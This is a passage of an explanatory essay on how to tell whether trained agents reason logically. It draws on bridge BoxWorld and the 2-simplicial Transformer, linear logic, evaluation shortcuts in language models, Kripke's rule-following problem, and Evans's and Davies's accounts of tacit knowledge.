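The game was a variant of BoxWorld, a puzzle that researchers designed to test planning and reasoning in trained agents. The player moves around a small grid of coloured keys and locked boxes. Each box has a lock of one colour and holds a key of another. To open it, the player steps on the lock while carrying a key of the lock's colour. This uses up the key and gives the player the one inside. The aim is to reach a white key called the Gem.

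In the new version, bridge BoxWorld, the Gem's box has two locks of different colours, and the player must hold both keys at once. Two loose keys lie on the board, and each starts a path of boxes that leads to one of the Gem's locks. The two paths have the same length and no colours in common. Half of the boards also have one extra box, the bridge. Its lock has a colour from one path, and the key inside has a colour from the other. Opening it uses up a key the player needs and makes the puzzle unsolvable.

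A small board might contain the following:

| Item | Lock | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| loose key | none | red key |
| loose key | none | blue key |
| box 1 | red | green key |
| box 2 | blue | yellow key |
| box 3 | red | yellow key |
| Gem's box | green and yellow | Gem |

The player should use the red key on box 1 to get a green key and the blue key on box 2 to get a yellow key, and then use both new keys to open the Gem's box. A player who spends the red key on box 3, the bridge, gets a yellow key instead. Box 2 can then provide only a second yellow key, so the player never gets the green key that the Gem's box requires.

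The agent receives 10 points for the Gem and 1 for each loose key and each ordinary box. It loses 1 point for opening the bridge, which ends the episode. An agent can therefore lose the game with a positive score, since one that picks up both loose keys and then opens the bridge finishes with 1 point.

### Why linear logic fits the game

Clift and colleagues treat the game as an argument by letting each colour stand for a statement. "Red" means the player can get a red key. A loose red key makes "red" a premise, and box 1 appears to add the premise "if red then green".

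Ordinary logic would then give the wrong answer, because it allows a premise to be used more than once, whereas the red key in the game opens box 1 or box 3 but not both. In ordinary logic, "red", "if red then green" and "if red then yellow" together imply both green and yellow, the two keys that open the Gem's box, so the bridge would be harmless and the blue key unnecessary.

Linear logic, which the French logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, avoids this. It emphasizes "the role of formulas as resources" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Linear Logic*). The linear implication red ⊸ green means that one can give up red and get green. The linear conjunction green ⊗ yellow means having both at once. Unlike with the "and" of ordinary logic, with ⊗, having two yellow keys is different from having one. The Gem's box is written as green ⊗ yellow ⊸ Gem. A way of solving the board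 then corresponds to a proof that the Gem can be obtained from what is on the board.

In strict linear logic, a proof must use every premise exactly once, so if box 3 were an ordinary premise, the player would have to open the bridge. The appendix avoids this by treating each box as a small ready-made proof, which the player can add to a larger proof or leave out.

### Finding the bridge by reasoning

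Clift and colleagues describe a strategy for this game that would count as logical reasoning by their standard. They call two boxes a source if their locks have the same colour and their contents differ, and a sink if their contents have the same colour and their locks differ. Each colour has only one place on one path, so two boxes can share a lock colour or a contents colour only if one of them is the bridge.

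On the board above, boxes 1 and 3 are a source, because both have red locks. Boxes 2 and 3 are a sink, because both contain yellow keys. The player can reason as follows:

1. The bridge is box 1 or box 3.
2. The bridge is box 2 or box 3.
3. If it were not box 3, it would have to be both box 1 and box 2.
4. There is only one bridge, so it is box 3.

The third step applies the inference of Chrysippus's dog twice, once to each pair. Clift and colleagues classify recognising sources and sinks as perception, and combining them as logical reasoning. The rule still relies on facts about this game, such as there never being more than one bridge, but the inference from those facts to the conclusion would be valid anywhere.

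The rule needs some repairs. A bridge can start from a colour on the Gem's own locks or lead to the colour of a loose key, and then the player will find a source and a sink only by counting the Gem's box and the loose keys as boxes too. But the Gem's box then needs an exception. Its two locks have different colours and both lead to the Gem, so it looks like a sink, although neither half is the bridge. Timing is also a problem, because a player who opens box 2 first removes half of the sink from the board. Someone with a good memory could still use the rule, but the agents had no memory of earlier moves and would have to work out the missing half from the yellow key they were carrying.

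### The experiment

Clift and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, both built on the Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to determine how much information each item in the input takes from each of the others. The relational agent follows the design from the original BoxWorld research and applies attention to pairs of items. The simplicial agent also applies it to triples, such as two keys and the box that needs both. (In geometry, a triangle is a 2-simplex, hence the name.) Computing a score for every triple would be too slow, so the network first gathers information into two extra "virtual" items and considers only triples that include pairs of these.

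They first checked that their relational agent could play the original BoxWorld, where it solved over 93 per cent of puzzles after 2.35 billion steps. A step is one action, such as moving one square left. For bridge BoxWorld they used a 7 by 9 grid, 20 colours, and paths of length 1 to 3, counting the Gem's box. They trained each kind of agent four times, for up to 5.5 billion steps or until it stopped improving. They did not limit the number of steps in an episode or start the agents on easier puzzles.

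On average, the simplicial agents did clearly better than the relational ones. Their network was slower to run, but they stayed ahead when Clift and colleagues allowed for this. Making the relational network deeper did not seem to help, since two further runs with twice as many attention layers never exceeded a win rate of 0.85. Four runs of each kind is a small sample, and the researchers warn that results in this field are often hard to reproduce.

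The training curves of both kinds of agent flatten for a time at about that same 0.85. Half of the boards have no bridge, and an agent cannot fail on those, so it needs to win only 70 per cent of the rest to reach 0.85 overall.

Some of the boards with a bridge are also very easy. If the paths have length 1, the two loose keys open the Gem's box directly and the bridge is the only other box on the board. To win, an agent only has to pick up both keys and leave the bridge alone. Clift and colleagues found that the rise to 0.85 came mainly from learning to solve these boards. Each path length occurs equally often, so they make up a third of the boards with a bridge. An agent that won all the easy boards and scored 0.85 overall would win only about 55 per cent of the other boards with a bridge, hardly better than choosing at random between the bridge and the right box.

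An agent could achieve a win rate above 0.85 without working out which box is the bridge. Suppose it saves any key that fits one of the Gem's locks for the Gem, and guesses whenever a key fits two other boxes. In 11 out of 18 boards with a bridge, the bridge takes one of the keys needed for the Gem, so the agent would avoid it. It would win half of the others by guessing, for a total of about 81 per cent of the boards with a bridge and 90 per cent of all boards. Saving keys for the Gem may well involve some reasoning about keys, but it doesn't involve sources and sinks. Nobody has shown that the agents used this rule, but since it would win so often, an overall win rate of 0.85 or even 0.90 is weak evidence that an agent can find the bridge.

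Even the best agent sometimes failed. Murfet's *Code repository for the 2-simplicial Transformer* includes what he describes as "not cherry-picked" videos of the best simplicial agent, and in some of them the agent opens the bridge.

### What they found inside the agent

Clift and colleagues then examined the best simplicial agent to see whether it had learned to use attention to triples and whether it had learned a form of logical reasoning. They studied pictures of its attention during play and described their answers as "anecdotal".

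One part of the ordinary attention seemed to track which keys the agent was carrying, and another linked squares of the same colour. An agent would need this information to notice a source or a sink, but it would need it just as much to match keys to locks. The attention to triples was similar across most of the board, but often differed for the Gem's locks, the player, and the squares connected with the keys in hand. The authors concluded that the agent had learned to use attention to triples. They suggested that this attention helped the agent avoid bridges, since it was the only important difference between the two designs.

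They could not tell whether the agent was reasoning logically, because they found nothing in its attention patterns that they could recognise as a homomorphic image of a correct strategy. This isn't evidence that it wasn't, since they looked at only one agent, by eye, and a strategy could be spread over parts of the network that pictures of attention don't show. Later methods for looking inside networks go further. They also didn't test the agent on boards designed to separate the source-and-sink rule from rules that usually give the same answer, which would have been informative whatever was in the weights.

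### Every winning run is a proof

It might seem that an observer could skip the weights, because the appendix also explains how to turn an agent's behaviour into a proof in linear logic. Each box or loose key comes with a sequent. Box 1, for instance, has red ⊢ green. When the player opens a box, the key for its lock is replaced by the key inside, and everything else in the player's hands stays the same. On the small board, a successful run becomes:

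1. ⊢ red (the player picks up the red key)
2. red ⊢ red ⊗ blue (picks up the blue key)
3. red ⊗ blue ⊢ green ⊗ blue (opens box 1)
4. green ⊗ blue ⊢ green ⊗ yellow (opens box 2)
5. green ⊗ yellow ⊢ Gem (opens the Gem's box)

The right-hand side of each line is the left-hand side of the next. A rule of logic called cut joins such lines by removing what they share, and joining all five gives ⊢ Gem, a proof that the Gem can be obtained. An agent that reaches the Gem has therefore constructed a proof, which supports the comparison between the game and an argument.

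The method turns any successful run into a proof, even if the agent did not reason. An agent that wandered at random and happened to open box 1 before box 3 would produce the same proof as one that had worked out where the bridge was. On a board without a bridge, random wandering always produces a proof eventually. Losing runs also translate into valid proofs, but not of the intended conclusion. For example, a player who picks up both loose keys and opens box 3 has proved yellow ⊗ blue. The steps are always valid because the programmer built the logic into the rules, as in the two-road game with its forced moves, so a player cannot open a red lock with a blue key.

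The translation also applies to games other than BoxWorld. In *Ceptre*, a language for designing games and other interactive systems, Martens presents a general correspondence between playing a game and searching for a proof in linear logic. If playing by the rules amounts to searching for a proof in so many games, then the fact that an agent's moves form a proof does not distinguish a reasoner from a lucky player.

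The proof's five lines also leave out the most interesting step, which is working out that box 3 is the bridge. If the agent inferred this and avoided the box, it was reasoning about which proof to build, and that reasoning does not appear in the finished proof. The translation records only what happened to the keys. To learn why the agent chose box 1, an observer needs to know what it would have done on other boards, or what was going on inside it.

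### The published version and later work

Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2020) kept the same title and abstract in the version they published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, so they still call the design useful "for logical reasoning". But they changed the emphasis, moving the source-and-sink rule into the main text to illustrate why a network might benefit from attention to triples. They explain that in the original BoxWorld, an agent can spot a dead end because the key inside it fits no lock, and then work backwards. In bridge BoxWorld, every path eventually reaches the Gem, so it is less clear how an agent could find the bridge by considering only two things at a time.

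In the main text, they now analyse only whether the agent uses attention to triples, and they leave out the open question about logical reasoning. They conclude that the agent does use this attention "in a meaningful way". The change made the paper a tidier one about network design, on which the experiment gave better evidence, but a reader of the main text would not learn that the authors had looked for a logical strategy in the agent and been unable to identify one.

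Later work has used attention to triples to try to improve language models. In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) found small gains on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning in their larger models but none in their smallest. In *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026) reduced the computation the method needs.

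## Why is one game not enough, and what do repeated games show?

Writing out one correct proof may not show that a person reasons logically. Clift and colleagues describe a person who attempts a thousand similar proofs and applies the rules correctly in only one. An observer who saw only that proof would conclude that the person was reasoning logically, and would have to take the conclusion back after learning about the others. But requiring all thousand proofs to be correct would be too strict, because even mathematicians would fail.

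This argument treats logical reasoning as a lasting feature of a player. The player may still have reasoned well the one time they succeeded and guessed the other 999 times. If the success came on the thousandth attempt, the player may finally have learned how to succeed, and the next thousand attempts could go very differently.

Clift and colleagues' other argument is that a prover can win without a proof if the refuter asks for the wrong thing. Their example is "A or B", where the prover can prove only A and the refuter demands A. In Lorenzen's game, however, the player who states "A or B" chooses which half to defend. This prover could choose A every time and would deserve to win, since a proof of A is also a proof of "A or B".

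In a game about "A and B", the refuter chooses which of the two claims the other player must defend. Suppose a student claims that there are infinitely many prime numbers and that four colours are enough to colour any map. The student knows Euclid's short proof about primes but not the very long one about maps. If the refuter asks about primes, the student wins, and nobody finds out that the student doesn't know the proof about maps.

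### How much is a win worth?

Suppose a reasoner wins 95 per cent of plays, and a half-informed player like the student wins 50 per cent because the refuter picks a half at random. The reasoner is then 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely to win a play, so one win favours the reasoner by only 1.9 to 1. If the plays are independent, these ratios multiply, and ten wins favour the reasoner by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613 to 1. The half-informed player is ten times as likely to lose a play, so nine wins and one loss favour the reasoner by only about 32 to 1.

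The observer's conclusion should also depend on how common each kind of player is. If half-informed players are a hundred times as common as reasoners, the odds after ten wins are about 6 to 1 that the player is a reasoner. After nine wins and a loss, the player is still more likely to be half-informed, by about 3 to 1.

The observer can learn much faster by noting what the refuter asked. The student always wins on primes and always loses on maps. A win on primes therefore very slightly favours the student over the reasoner, while a single win on maps rules the student out.

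One play can all but rule out luck. If a proof takes twenty steps, and only one of ten legal moves is right at each step, a player moving at random has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding it. But a player who had memorised the proof would produce it every time. When a proof is long, the observer therefore needs more plays mainly to rule out explanations such as memorisation.

More plays also show more of a player's strategy. In the two-road game, the refuter had one choice between two replies, so the prover's strategy had two branches. Three such choices in a row give eight branches. If all eight are equally likely, seeing them all takes about 22 plays on average, including eight spent waiting for the last one. Even after 22 plays, there is more than a one in three chance that some branch has not come up. With ten choices there are 1,024 branches, and seeing them all takes about 7,700 plays on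 average. An experimenter can see every branch much sooner by choosing the refuter's replies.

If reasoning and a shortcut would each win 95 per cent of plays, repeating the game can never show which one the player is using. Each win or loss is equally likely under both explanations, so even a million plays would leave the odds between them unchanged.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out a shortcut of this kind in their own test. They gave language models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", describing a line of up to 1,024 people, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Linking the statements could take over a thousand steps. But the person at the front appears in only one statement, as the one in front, so a model could answer from that statement alone.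 This shortcut is always right, however long the line and however many lines the experimenter tries, so detecting it requires a different question, such as one about two people in the middle.

### Competence and performance

A player who loses may still know the right rule. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of an English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake but knows the past tense of "swim". When the same speaker can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

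The distinction applies to success as well as failure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) contrasts a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes and rarely to excuse failures. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, to avoid assuming that machines have knowledge.

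Conditions can fall short of ideal in several ways. The test may require a skill other than the one being tested. In one experiment that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, researchers asked language models which sentence was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. A system may also have too little opportunity to compute, like someone who can do a sum on paper but not in their head. Or one process may interfere with another. A small network trained on clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after a fixed point, can contain a general method for adding and still give wrong answers because answers it memorised earlier interfere.

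Some failures are more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Language models have been known for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains that a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters.

An observer who believes in an agent's competence can find an excuse for every failure. Such an excuse is credible only if removing the supposed obstacle improves the agent's performance. Firestone gives one example where it did and one where it didn't. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects floating in mid-air, which required them only to look, the babies stared for longer, as if surprised. Chimpanzees cannot make the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign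 language instead. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar, so his vocal tract had not been the obstacle.

The same approach works for an agent that eliminates alternatives among three corridors but fails with six. If it succeeds when the experimenter marks the corridors it has already searched, its problem was probably memory. If it still fails, that is better evidence than the first failure that it never had the general rule.

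### What the mistakes look like

Two players with the same score can make very different mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who answers 28 to 19 + 19 because she never carries the 1. She has a rule, though it is the wrong one, and an observer who noticed it could predict that she would answer 42 to 35 + 17. Someone who guessed might get as many sums wrong, but nobody could predict the answers.

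How quickly errors increase with difficulty also helps show whether a system has learned a rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that a system that has learned a rule should get gradually worse as problems get longer, because of limits such as memory, while one that has learned only patterns in its training examples should get abruptly worse once problems go beyond those examples. The researchers gave language models a step-by-step rule for addition and asked them to write out each step and then the sum. As the numbers grew from 5 digits to 35, the share of correct sums fell from 90 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-32B and from 82 per cent to zero for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

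If a model made slips at random, equally often at every digit, Qwen's 90 per cent at 5 digits would become 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, at 35. Its actual score of 39 per cent is not far below this. Llama's 82 per cent would become 25 per cent, so its fall to zero needs another explanation.

Qwen's written steps do not support the view that it was like a careful player who sometimes slips, though its results might look that way. It executed the rule correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct sums at 5 digits. Qwen could evidently add by some other method, possibly a perfectly good one, so a correct answer was poor evidence that it had followed the rule in the prompt.

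Pairs of equivalent questions can reveal mistakes that an average score doesn't show. Jiang and Zhai asked each question about the line of people twice, the second time replacing some statements like "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy". Across all line lengths, GPT-5-mini scored similarly on the two versions, 70 per cent on the first and 72 per cent on the second, but in about a third of the pairs it got only one version right. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 scored 77.5 per cent on the original wording but got both versions right in only 56.8 per cent of pairs. When the experimenters changed "front" and "behind" to "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78 per cent of the original questions, although "yes" was the right answer only half the time.

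These models answered with little or no reasoning first. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting got over 99 per cent right on both versions, at lengths up to 1,024. This is consistent with some of the earlier models failing because they had too little chance to compute, though GPT-5.4 could also have used the shortcut. Jiang and Zhai emphasise that a finite test can show that a model fails their standard but cannot prove that it would meet the standard on every problem of the same kind.

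One task in *LogicSkills* (2026), a set of formal logic tests for language models, was to pick out the valid conclusions. In 58 per cent of the wrong responses, the model chose the right answer along with invalid ones. The models that made errors more often had trouble rejecting invalid arguments than recognising valid ones, which a simple count of errors would not show.

### Can someone follow a rule only once?

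Clift and colleagues say that a single play is not enough evidence. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein went further. According to *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, he held that a rule cannot have been obeyed only once. He saw rules as customs, and compared following a rule to going by a signpost, which someone can do only where people regularly use signposts. If he is right, the single play contains no rule-following for an observer to find, even one who knows everything about it.

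This need not mean that every rule must be used twice. Someone who invents a card game and plays it once seems to have followed its rules, but there was already an existing practice of playing many other games. A trained agent has no such practice of its own. Its designers have customs about proofs and rewards, but it is much less clear whether these can make the agent's behaviour rule-following than it is in the card player's case.

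Saul Kripke drew a further problem from Wittgenstein in 1982, though he presented the argument without endorsing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57 and is 5 otherwise. All your past sums fit quus as well as plus, so to go on as before, perhaps you should answer 5.

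Suppose an agent has eliminated alternatives correctly at every junction with up to ten roads. Its record fits the rule "take the only road left", but it also fits "take the only road left if the junction has at most ten roads, and otherwise take the first". An experimenter can refute the second rule by testing eleven roads, but that test can't refute a rule that switches to the first road at twelve. However many plays the observer has seen, infinitely many rules fit all of them.

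Kripke's sceptic claims that even if you knew every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, none of them would make it true that you meant plus. This goes beyond the point that evidence is limited. Someone observing an animal or agent has the more modest problem of working out what it will do next and why. Some replies to Kripke help with that problem even if they do not satisfy the sceptic.

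One reply is that to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum, even in cases that never come up. But nobody is disposed to add numbers too large to think about. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on a distant star even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be there and still be an ordinary glass, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Dispositions also include bad habits. If the woman who never carries means by "+" whatever fits the answers she is disposed to give, then 28 is the right answer to "19 + 19" as she means it. For an observer, dispositions are still worth investigating, because a new test can reveal what an agent would do in a situation it has not yet met.

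David Lewis replied that adding is a more natural way to continue than quadding, which treats large numbers differently for no reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether his notion of naturalness, which he also used to explain laws of nature, extends to mathematical functions. Kripke had already rejected an appeal to simplicity, arguing that it can help to choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact. An observer who assumes that there is a fact can still use simplicity to decide which rule to favour.

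Other philosophers hold that meaning plus is a basic fact that nothing simpler explains. Kripke thought this left it a mystery, and it gives an observer nothing to look for. In the solution he found in Wittgenstein, members of a community say that Jones means plus if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. A wrong answer should at least "seem to agree with ours in procedure". Observers do something similar when they examine patterns of error. But Barman and colleagues note that a language model in a test is judged only against a fixed list of past judgements, whereas people continue to correct a speaker's mistakes.

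### When a few cases are enough

Nobody suspects a child of quadding, but trained networks do something like it. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) reports that a Transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error performed at chance by length 50. An observer who had tested it a million times on strings of 40 symbols or fewer, and concluded that it could reverse strings of any length, would have been wrong.

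He and Wu trace the difference to what a learner responds to. Suppose one learner reverses a string by storing each symbol under its position. If it has only seen 40 positions, its training doesn't determine what it will do at the 41st. Another learner moves a counter up by one for each symbol it hears. To answer, it recalls the symbol it heard the last time the counter showed its current value, says that symbol, and moves the counter down by one. It responds only to whether two counter values match, not to the values themselves.

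The second learner's next action depends on whether it is listening or answering, which symbol it hears and which it recalls. He and Wu count eight such situations, and all eight occur in strings of two symbols, so a string of 500 contains nothing new to the learner. They prove that for any task and any fixed, finite set of situations, some finite test size is enough. A learner limited to those situations that is correct on every input up to that size is correct on every input its memory can hold. For a learner that responds to position, no test size is enough, because another learner could behave identically up to that size and differently beyond it. He and Wu built a machine that works like the second learner and trained it on strings of at most five symbols. After they enlarged its memory, it reversed a string of a million symbols.

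This is a good answer to the observer's version of Kripke's problem, though a sceptic could still ask what makes the machine's answers correct. It also suggests that a few junctions would be enough if the agent responds only to whether a single road is left, because it then meets the same two cases everywhere. An agent that responds to the number of roads it has ruled out meets a new number at each larger junction. The observer therefore has to know which kind of agent it is. A test suggested by He and Wu needs only short inputs. It shifts all the learner's counters, or its count of steps, by the same amount. If the learner's answers change, it was responding to the values. An experimenter can often make such a change directly in an artificial agent, but it is hard to see how to do so in an animal.

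### Learning during the test

A player that repeats a test may learn the answer from the test itself. In bridge BoxWorld, for example, the agent learned from the same training episodes that tested it, so a win late in training reflects what it had learned by then.

Suppose an animal has to choose between two cups, one of which hides food. It guesses for the first 20 trials, then learns to follow a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time. After 100 trials it has chosen correctly about 86 times, far more than the 50 expected from guessing. An observer who looked only at the total might credit the animal with an ability it didn't have when the test began.

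The obvious remedy is to count only the first trial, before any reward can teach the animal what to do. But each animal then provides only one result, and with two cups a guess is right half the time. If ten animals all choose correctly, luck is a poor explanation, since ten guessers would all be right only about once in a thousand experiments. Eight out of ten could be luck, but it is also the expected result if six animals could reason and the other four guessed, and the total doesn't show which animals reasoned.

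Using new materials on every trial gives each animal many first trials. If the cups, their positions and the food keep changing, the animal cannot succeed by learning that the food is under the blue cup. It can still learn a habit that carries over, such as avoiding whichever cup the experimenter touched last. Jiang and Zhai face the same problem with language models, which may have seen published test questions during training. They generate new questions, but acknowledge that a model might have learned how the generator works, or a shortcut that fits all its questions.

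Removing feedback prevents this kind of learning during the test, but makes it harder to keep the animal motivated. An animal that never gets food may stop trying, and one that gets food whatever it chooses has no reason to choose carefully. Experimenters can compromise by putting a few unrewarded test trials among familiar rewarded ones, as long as the animal can't tell them apart.

All this is easier with a trained agent. The experimenter can stop its weights from changing and clear its memory after each play, so that every one of a thousand plays is a first trial by the same agent. Both precautions are needed, because a language model with fixed weights can still learn from earlier questions and answers if they remain in its prompt.

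Too little practice can also make a test unfair. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at judging sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The examples may have explained the task or taught part of the skill, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by giving practice that doesn't involve the inference under test. For example, an animal could first learn to find food under a single cup, which would teach it that cups hide food without teaching it to eliminate alternatives.

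## What is an implicit strategy, and when does it contain rules?

A mathematician can write out a proof and still be unable to say how she found it. The proof is a strategy for defending one claim, because it contains an answer to every challenge a refuter could make. Her skill at finding proofs is also a strategy, but it covers many claims, including some she has not yet seen, and she has never written it down.

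A trained agent is in a similar position. Anyone who watches it win a single board of bridge BoxWorld can write down its strategy for that board as a list of boxes to open. Its policy also determines what it would do on every other board, but nobody can simply read that off the weights. When Clift and colleagues call the weights of a successful agent an implicit strategy for proving sequents, they mean the policy, and they leave open whether the weights contain anything like a rule.

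Conversely, a policy can be explicit even though the strategy for any particular board remains unknown until a computer runs the search. For example, a programmer could write the instruction "work through every possible order of opening the boxes, and use the first that reaches the Gem" without having solved a single board.

Logicians usually leave strategies implicit too. Van Benthem calls them "unsung heroes" in *Reasoning About Strategies*. For example, the central result about argument games is that a claim is valid exactly when the prover has a winning strategy, but the result doesn't specify that strategy. Van Benthem compares a notation for saying that a player has some strategy with one that names the strategy. Logicians need both, because there is no strategy to name when they want to say that a player has none.

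He also shows that a strategy can be explicit and still contain almost no guidance. Under the strategy "be successful", a player chooses only moves after which success is still possible. In BoxWorld this means never opening a box that would put the Gem out of reach. The advice is correct, but a player can follow it only by already knowing which positions are solvable. A player could also obey it without ever reaching the Gem, by wandering around the board forever. Van Benthem observes that most useful strategies test for facts about the present or the past, not the future. For example, the source-and-sink rule for finding the bridge uses only the colours of locks and keys. An observer describing an agent's rule should likewise state it in terms of things the agent could detect at the time.

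Treating the choice of board as the refuter's first move would remove the distinction between the two levels. The policy would then be a strategy for one enormous game. Van Benthem, in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategies*, considers such a "supergame", which would include every change of circumstances in advance, and finds it far removed from what people normally mean by a plan. A good plan should survive small changes that nobody listed beforehand, and he notes that many strategies in game theory don't.

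### Why written rules are not enough

If logic consists of rules, it may seem that an agent cannot be reasoning logically unless its rules are stated somewhere. But a stated rule does nothing until someone applies it. Lewis Carroll made this point in a short dialogue of 1895 between Achilles and a tortoise. The Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid:

- A: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
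- B: the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write C in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs D (if A, B and C are true, Z must be true), and months later he is still writing down further statements of this kind.

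Carroll didn't explain the moral, but Achilles seems to go wrong by treating a rule of inference as another premise. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, it still has to draw the conclusion. In 1945 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the story to argue that knowing a rule of inference means knowing how to infer, not knowing an extra fact. He made a similar argument about intelligent action in general. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act.

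Ryle later described a boy who learns chess by watching, without hearing or reading the rules. The boy knows how to play if he normally makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones, and protests when his opponent makes a forbidden one. A boy who could recite the rules but not make the moves would not know how to play. Van Benthem finds a similar gap between knowing a plan and understanding it. He reports suggestions that understanding a plan includes knowing what effects it would have in other circumstances and being able to modify it.

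The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction in 2001, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. But even on their view, people often can't state those facts. So an observer shouldn't disqualify an agent merely because its strategy is implicit, because that standard would disqualify people too.

Ryle's argument doesn't show that every successful performance involves a rule. A marble dropped into a bowl settles at the lowest point every time without knowing how to do anything. An observer therefore needs a way to tell an agent that has a rule from one whose behaviour merely fits it.

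### A hundred facts or twenty words

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which are words such as "bald" and "happy". Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One speaker might understand them by knowing 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. Another might know what each of the 20 words means and how to combine a name with a predicate. Both would understand every sentence, so an examiner could not tell them apart by asking what the sentences mean.

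The speakers would differ in how they learned the language and how they went wrong. Ten sentences are enough to include every word once. If the second speaker can work out what the words mean from these, she can understand the other 90 without having met them. If she links a name to the wrong man, she will misunderstand all ten sentences that contain it, and if brain damage destroys her knowledge of that name, she will lose all ten. The first speaker has to learn the sentences one at a time, but can get one wrong, or lose one, without affecting the rest.

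According to Evans, tacitly knowing the meanings of the 20 words means having 20 dispositions, one for each word. Wright (1986) explains that the correct description of what speakers know therefore depends on the causal structure of the physical states, presumably brain states, behind their dispositions.

Martin Davies developed the idea into a test that applies to machines. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes Davies's notion of tacit knowledge as something between storing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. A system tacitly knows a rule if a single mechanism helps to cause all the responses that fit the rule. Budding's example is a network that answers "Paris" to many differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower's location. The network might have memorised an answer to each question, or it might have one mechanism for the tower's location. Altering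 that mechanism would change all the answers, while altering a memorised answer would change only one.

This also answers an objection by the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone could tell which of several rules guides a speaker if they all fit what the speaker says and the speaker can't state any of them. On Davies's account, the system would respond differently to interference depending on which rule guides it.

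Davies himself doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. He thought the inputs must share some feature that triggers the common mechanism, but a network's internal pattern for "coffee" varies with the words around it. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar, and cites experiments on language models as preliminary evidence. Those experiments intervene inside the network, but for the tests suggested by Evans's example, observing behaviour is enough, as long as the observer can watch it change.

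### Does an agent have one rule or a hundred habits?

Suppose an agent has learned to search for a target in ten kinds of hiding place, such as corridors, boxes and cupboards. It always chooses between two places of the same kind. There are ten ways it can find out that one of them is empty, such as looking inside or seeing a red light above it. That makes 100 kinds of problem, and the agent solves them all.

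The agent could have 100 separate habits, or it could have ten ways of recognising a pair of hiding places, ten ways of registering that one is empty, and a single step that combines them and sends the agent to the other place. That step would be its disjunctive syllogism. It corresponds to the rule in Evans's language that combines a name with a predicate, since the other 20 items only supply its premises.

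To find out which it is, an experimenter could teach the agent a new sign, such as a hum that means "empty", using only boxes. An agent with a single combining step should be able to use the hum in corridors and cupboards immediately, while one with separate habits will need training with each kind of place. The experimenter could then reverse the meaning of the hum for boxes and see whether the agent's choices in corridors reverse too. The experimenter can easily do all this with a copy of the agent, leaving the original unchanged.

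But retraining a network usually changes many weights at once, which can disturb behaviour in tasks that share no rule. The experimenter should therefore check which behaviour changes. If the agent has a separate item for each sign, it should treat the hum differently everywhere after the hum's meaning changes, and treat the red light as before. The agent could also have something in between, such as one combining step for signs it sees and another for signs it hears.

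Even a clear result would not show that the single step is a logical one. An agent that always went to whichever place was further from the sign would also use one mechanism for all 100 problems, and would carry a new sign over from boxes to corridors in the same way. Evans and Davies offer a way to find out whether there is a rule, but the observer still has to find out which rule it is. The agent may also use the rule only for a narrow purpose. Budding notes that people can use their beliefs for many purposes, whereas tacit knowledge typically operates in particular circumstances, such as when a speaker is forming a sentence. Similarly, the agent might eliminate alternatives perfectly when searching for targets but be unable to do so for anything else.

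### The machine that looks everything up

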